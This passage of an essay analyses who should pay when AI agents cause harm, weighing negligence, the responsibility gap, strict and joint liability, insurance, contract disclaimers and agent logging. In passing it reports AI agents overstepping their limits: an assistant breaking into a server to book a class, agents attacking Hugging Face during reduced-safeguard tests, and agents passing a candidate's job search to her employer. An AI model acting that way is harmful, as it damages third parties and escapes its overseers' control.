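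A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, fell below a reasonable standard, and caused a kind of loss that was reasonably foreseeable. The group found problems with each requirement. The firm that sold the assistant has no relationship with the cloud company's other customers, and a duty to them might amount to a duty to everyone. It is also unclear what more each party should have done. The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions better, and the seller could have tested for illegal behaviour. The user could have watched the agent all night, but that would have defeated most of the purpose of using it.

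Whether a harm is foreseeable depends on how one describes it. The law generally requires only that a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not how it would happen. If a firm's trading agent steals from other people's accounts, the firm can't excuse itself by saying that it expected only bad trades, because financial loss was foreseeable. Some members of the group went further and argued that, since everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen and accepted that risk. Others replied that this makes the foreseeability test meaningless unless one can name the kind of harm.

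The second group seems right about the sleeping woman. She knew software can go wrong, but it would be absurd to say she foresaw a break-in. OpenAI is in a much weaker position. It was testing cybersecurity abilities with reduced safeguards, so an intrusion into someone's systems is among the first harms one would think of. California's complaint calls the breach "entirely foreseeable," according to *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026). The warning signs help the state, but it will still have to show what precautions would have been reasonable.

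The recruiter's candidate has a harder case than either, even though the firms could perhaps have foreseen that an agent would disclose something to the wrong person. Many courts are reluctant to award strangers damages in negligence for purely financial losses. She would also need experts to work out what three firms' agents did, and they could easily charge more than the $30,000 she lost.

### The responsibility gap

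In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would do some harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible, however well a court established the facts. People can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets this condition. But when a machine learns its behaviour, the maker no longer writes the rules, and neither the maker nor the user can predict what they will be. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this "responsibility gap".

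One reply is that the makers still made a choice. Someone who releases an unpredictable dog in a playground can't defend himself by saying that he didn't know which child it would bite. This argument works well where the danger is fairly specific, as in a test of hacking abilities. It works less well for the assistant that broke into a server to book a class because, as the Singapore group pointed out, if a vague awareness that something might go wrong were enough, everyone who uses an agent would be to blame for whatever it did.

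The philosopher Sven Nyholm replied in 2018 that machines of this kind act together with people, who set their goals, supervise them and can change or stop them. He concluded that those people are responsible even for particular actions they didn't choose. His reply fits OpenAI, which could have stopped the tests in May. But supervision is becoming harder. Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators in September that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise in detail (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Firms can still decide how much access to give agents they can't supervise closely.

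A third reply is that Matthias's argument does not separate blame from the duty to pay compensation. A fair society might blame nobody for an accident that nobody could have foreseen and still make somebody pay for it, as Britain does when it requires insurers to compensate people hit by driverless cars. The argument gives little reason to leave the cost with the victim, who had even less control over the machine than its maker did.

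The remaining gap is real but probably smaller than he feared, and it has less to do with learning than one might think. If programmers had written the agents of X, Y and Z entirely by hand, with the same ordinary behavior, the invitation would still have gone to the woman's employer, because each firm knew only its own part. Her difficulty is mostly the problem of many hands, and a more predictable model would not solve it.

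### Paying without proof of fault

Strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, would spare victims much of this argument. The Singapore group compared AI agents with the reservoir in Rylands v Fletcher, an English case from 1868. Water escaped from the reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine, and the landowner had to pay although he hadn't been careless himself. Some members found the comparison useful for agents that behave unexpectedly, but others didn't want to class AI agents as dangerous things.

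Each view is reasonable for some uses. Running powerful models with weakened safeguards in a hacking test is much like keeping a reservoir above a mine. A rule limited to high-risk uses, which the group also considered, would cover such a test and leave lower-risk uses, such as arranging interviews, to ordinary law.

A legislature could help the woman by making several firms share liability. She could sue any of them for the whole loss, and the one that paid could then recover a share from the others. Suppose a court later decides that X bears 50% of the fault, Y 30% and Z 20%, but Z has gone bankrupt:

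| | Each firm pays only its own share | Firms are liable for the whole |
|---|---|---|
| X pays | $15,000 | $18,750 |
| Y pays | $9,000 | $11,250 |
| Z pays | $0 | $0 |
| The woman receives | $24,000 | $30,000 |

In the second column, X and Y cover Z's $6,000 in proportion to their own shares. This seems fairer than leaving the shortfall with the woman. But the firms still need the expensive investigation to divide the bill, and strict liability would treat a firm that tested its agent thoroughly like one that didn't test at all. Some members of the Singapore group answered that the careful firm also knew that agents are unpredictable. Others worried that firms would avoid useful products if their liability were unlimited. They discussed capping the amount or covering only harm within one or two steps of the agent's act. In the example of the hacked server, liability limited to one step might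 cover harm to the cloud company but not to the people whose identities thieves later stole.

Firms could also buy insurance. The panel that Keith covered discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, an American law that requires nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Insurance would guarantee that the woman got paid even if all three firms were small. It would matter less to a victim of OpenAI, which can probably pay for most harms. For a very large harm, a shared fund would give other AI companies a reason to care how their competitors run their tests.

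Srinivasan suggests a presumption that the developer of the agent in charge, here X, is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. There is a good case for this, because X's agent received the original request, chose Y's agent, and was the only one that knew why the invitation might be sensitive. In the terms used for driverless cars, X may well be the cheapest cost avoider. But X might respond by delegating only to its own agents, or to those of a few large firms that could repay it, which would shut out smaller developers.

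### Making the AI itself answer

A few people have proposed going further and giving AI systems their own legal status. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated autonomous robots as electronic persons, responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. The law already treats companies as persons that can own property, sign contracts and lose lawsuits. If an AI agent were a legal person with its own money, a victim wouldn't have to prove which of the agent's makers had made a mistake.

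An agent would have to get that money from somewhere. If its maker had to supply enough to cover any likely harm, the arrangement would amount to compulsory insurance. Without that requirement, a firm could assign its riskiest work to an agent with only $100. The people who run a company may also change their conduct to avoid a judgment against it. There is no good evidence that an agent would do the same unless its developer had trained it to, and in that case the developer seems the better party to sue.

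The idea looks even worse when applied to the test cases. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face breach would have one defendant or 700, since many of the agents were copies of the same model. The woman would have to sue three programs instead of three firms, and dividing the loss among them would be just as hard.

Governments have shown little interest in settling the liability of AI agents themselves. Asked in January 2026 about an agent's liability for carrying out a task wrongly, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo said it was "too early" to settle this for the agent itself, and that consumer protection laws still apply to companies, according to The Business Times. Aaron Rieke, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, told a panel that lawyers are going after companies rather than their models.

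### Contracts that send the loss back down

Whoever is legally liable, a contract may determine who bears the loss. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest AI providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Suppose X's terms include such a clause and a court orders the recruiter to pay the woman $30,000. The recruiter can't recover the money from X, even if the court thinks X's agent caused most of the problem.

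X can defend its clause by arguing that the recruiter knows what it uses the agent for, that X can't anticipate every task its customers will think of, and that a business that doesn't like the terms can buy another product or insurance. This argument is fair between two large companies that have negotiated, but much weaker when a small business must accept standard terms or go without the product, and can't inspect the agent. Disclaimers also tend to accumulate. If Z disclaims liability to Y, Y to X and X to the recruiter, the recruiter bears the loss even though it knows the least about how the loss happened.

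This has limits. A contract generally binds only the people who made it, so X's terms can't take away the woman's right to sue X. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to an injured person. Singapore restricts unfair contract terms. The lawyers in its working group also suggested that at some point, having warned of a bad outcome should no longer excuse a firm, but they didn't say where that point is. A warning that an agent "may act unexpectedly" should probably not excuse the firm, since the customer can't use it to prevent the harm.

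OpenAI had no customer to whom it could pass the loss from its July tests, so the breach is an unusually clear case. It may be a misleading guide to the more common accidents in which a small business was using a large company's agent.

### Who has to keep the records

Hugging Face's position was also unusual because one company held most of the records. OpenAI could trace the attack to its own agents, and METR could count the messages. In the invitation case, X has a record of what it sent to Y, and Y has a record of what it sent to Z, but neither the woman nor the recruiter has either record. The EU directive's rules on evidence would help with some claims, but only against a company the claimant has already identified.

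Srinivasan therefore wants regulators to require a record at every handover between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify, because even a complete log is of little use if nobody knows whose agent it describes. Parts of this system already exist, though no law yet requires firms to combine them. Google's Agent2Agent protocol and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol set out how agents and tools from different companies communicate, and the OpenTelemetry project has published a standard way to record what agents do. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been studying agent identity since February 2026.

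The proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced in September, would direct NIST to write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents on an organisation's network. Josh Gottheimer, one of its sponsors, compares this to putting licence plates on cars, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. The comparison is useful because a licence plate identifies a car but doesn't show who caused the crash. The bill would help an organisation discover whose agent is in its systems, as Hugging Face needed to do in July. It would help the woman less, since Z's agent never entered any network she owned.

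Full records create a privacy risk that supporters of traceability tend to overlook. If every handover were logged, three companies would store the woman's name, her work address and the fact that she was looking for another job, even though one such disclosure caused the harm. The firms could encrypt the contents, release them only to a court or an agreed auditor, and delete them once the time for bringing a claim had passed. If a firm lost its part of the record before then, the court could presume that the missing part would have counted against the firm.
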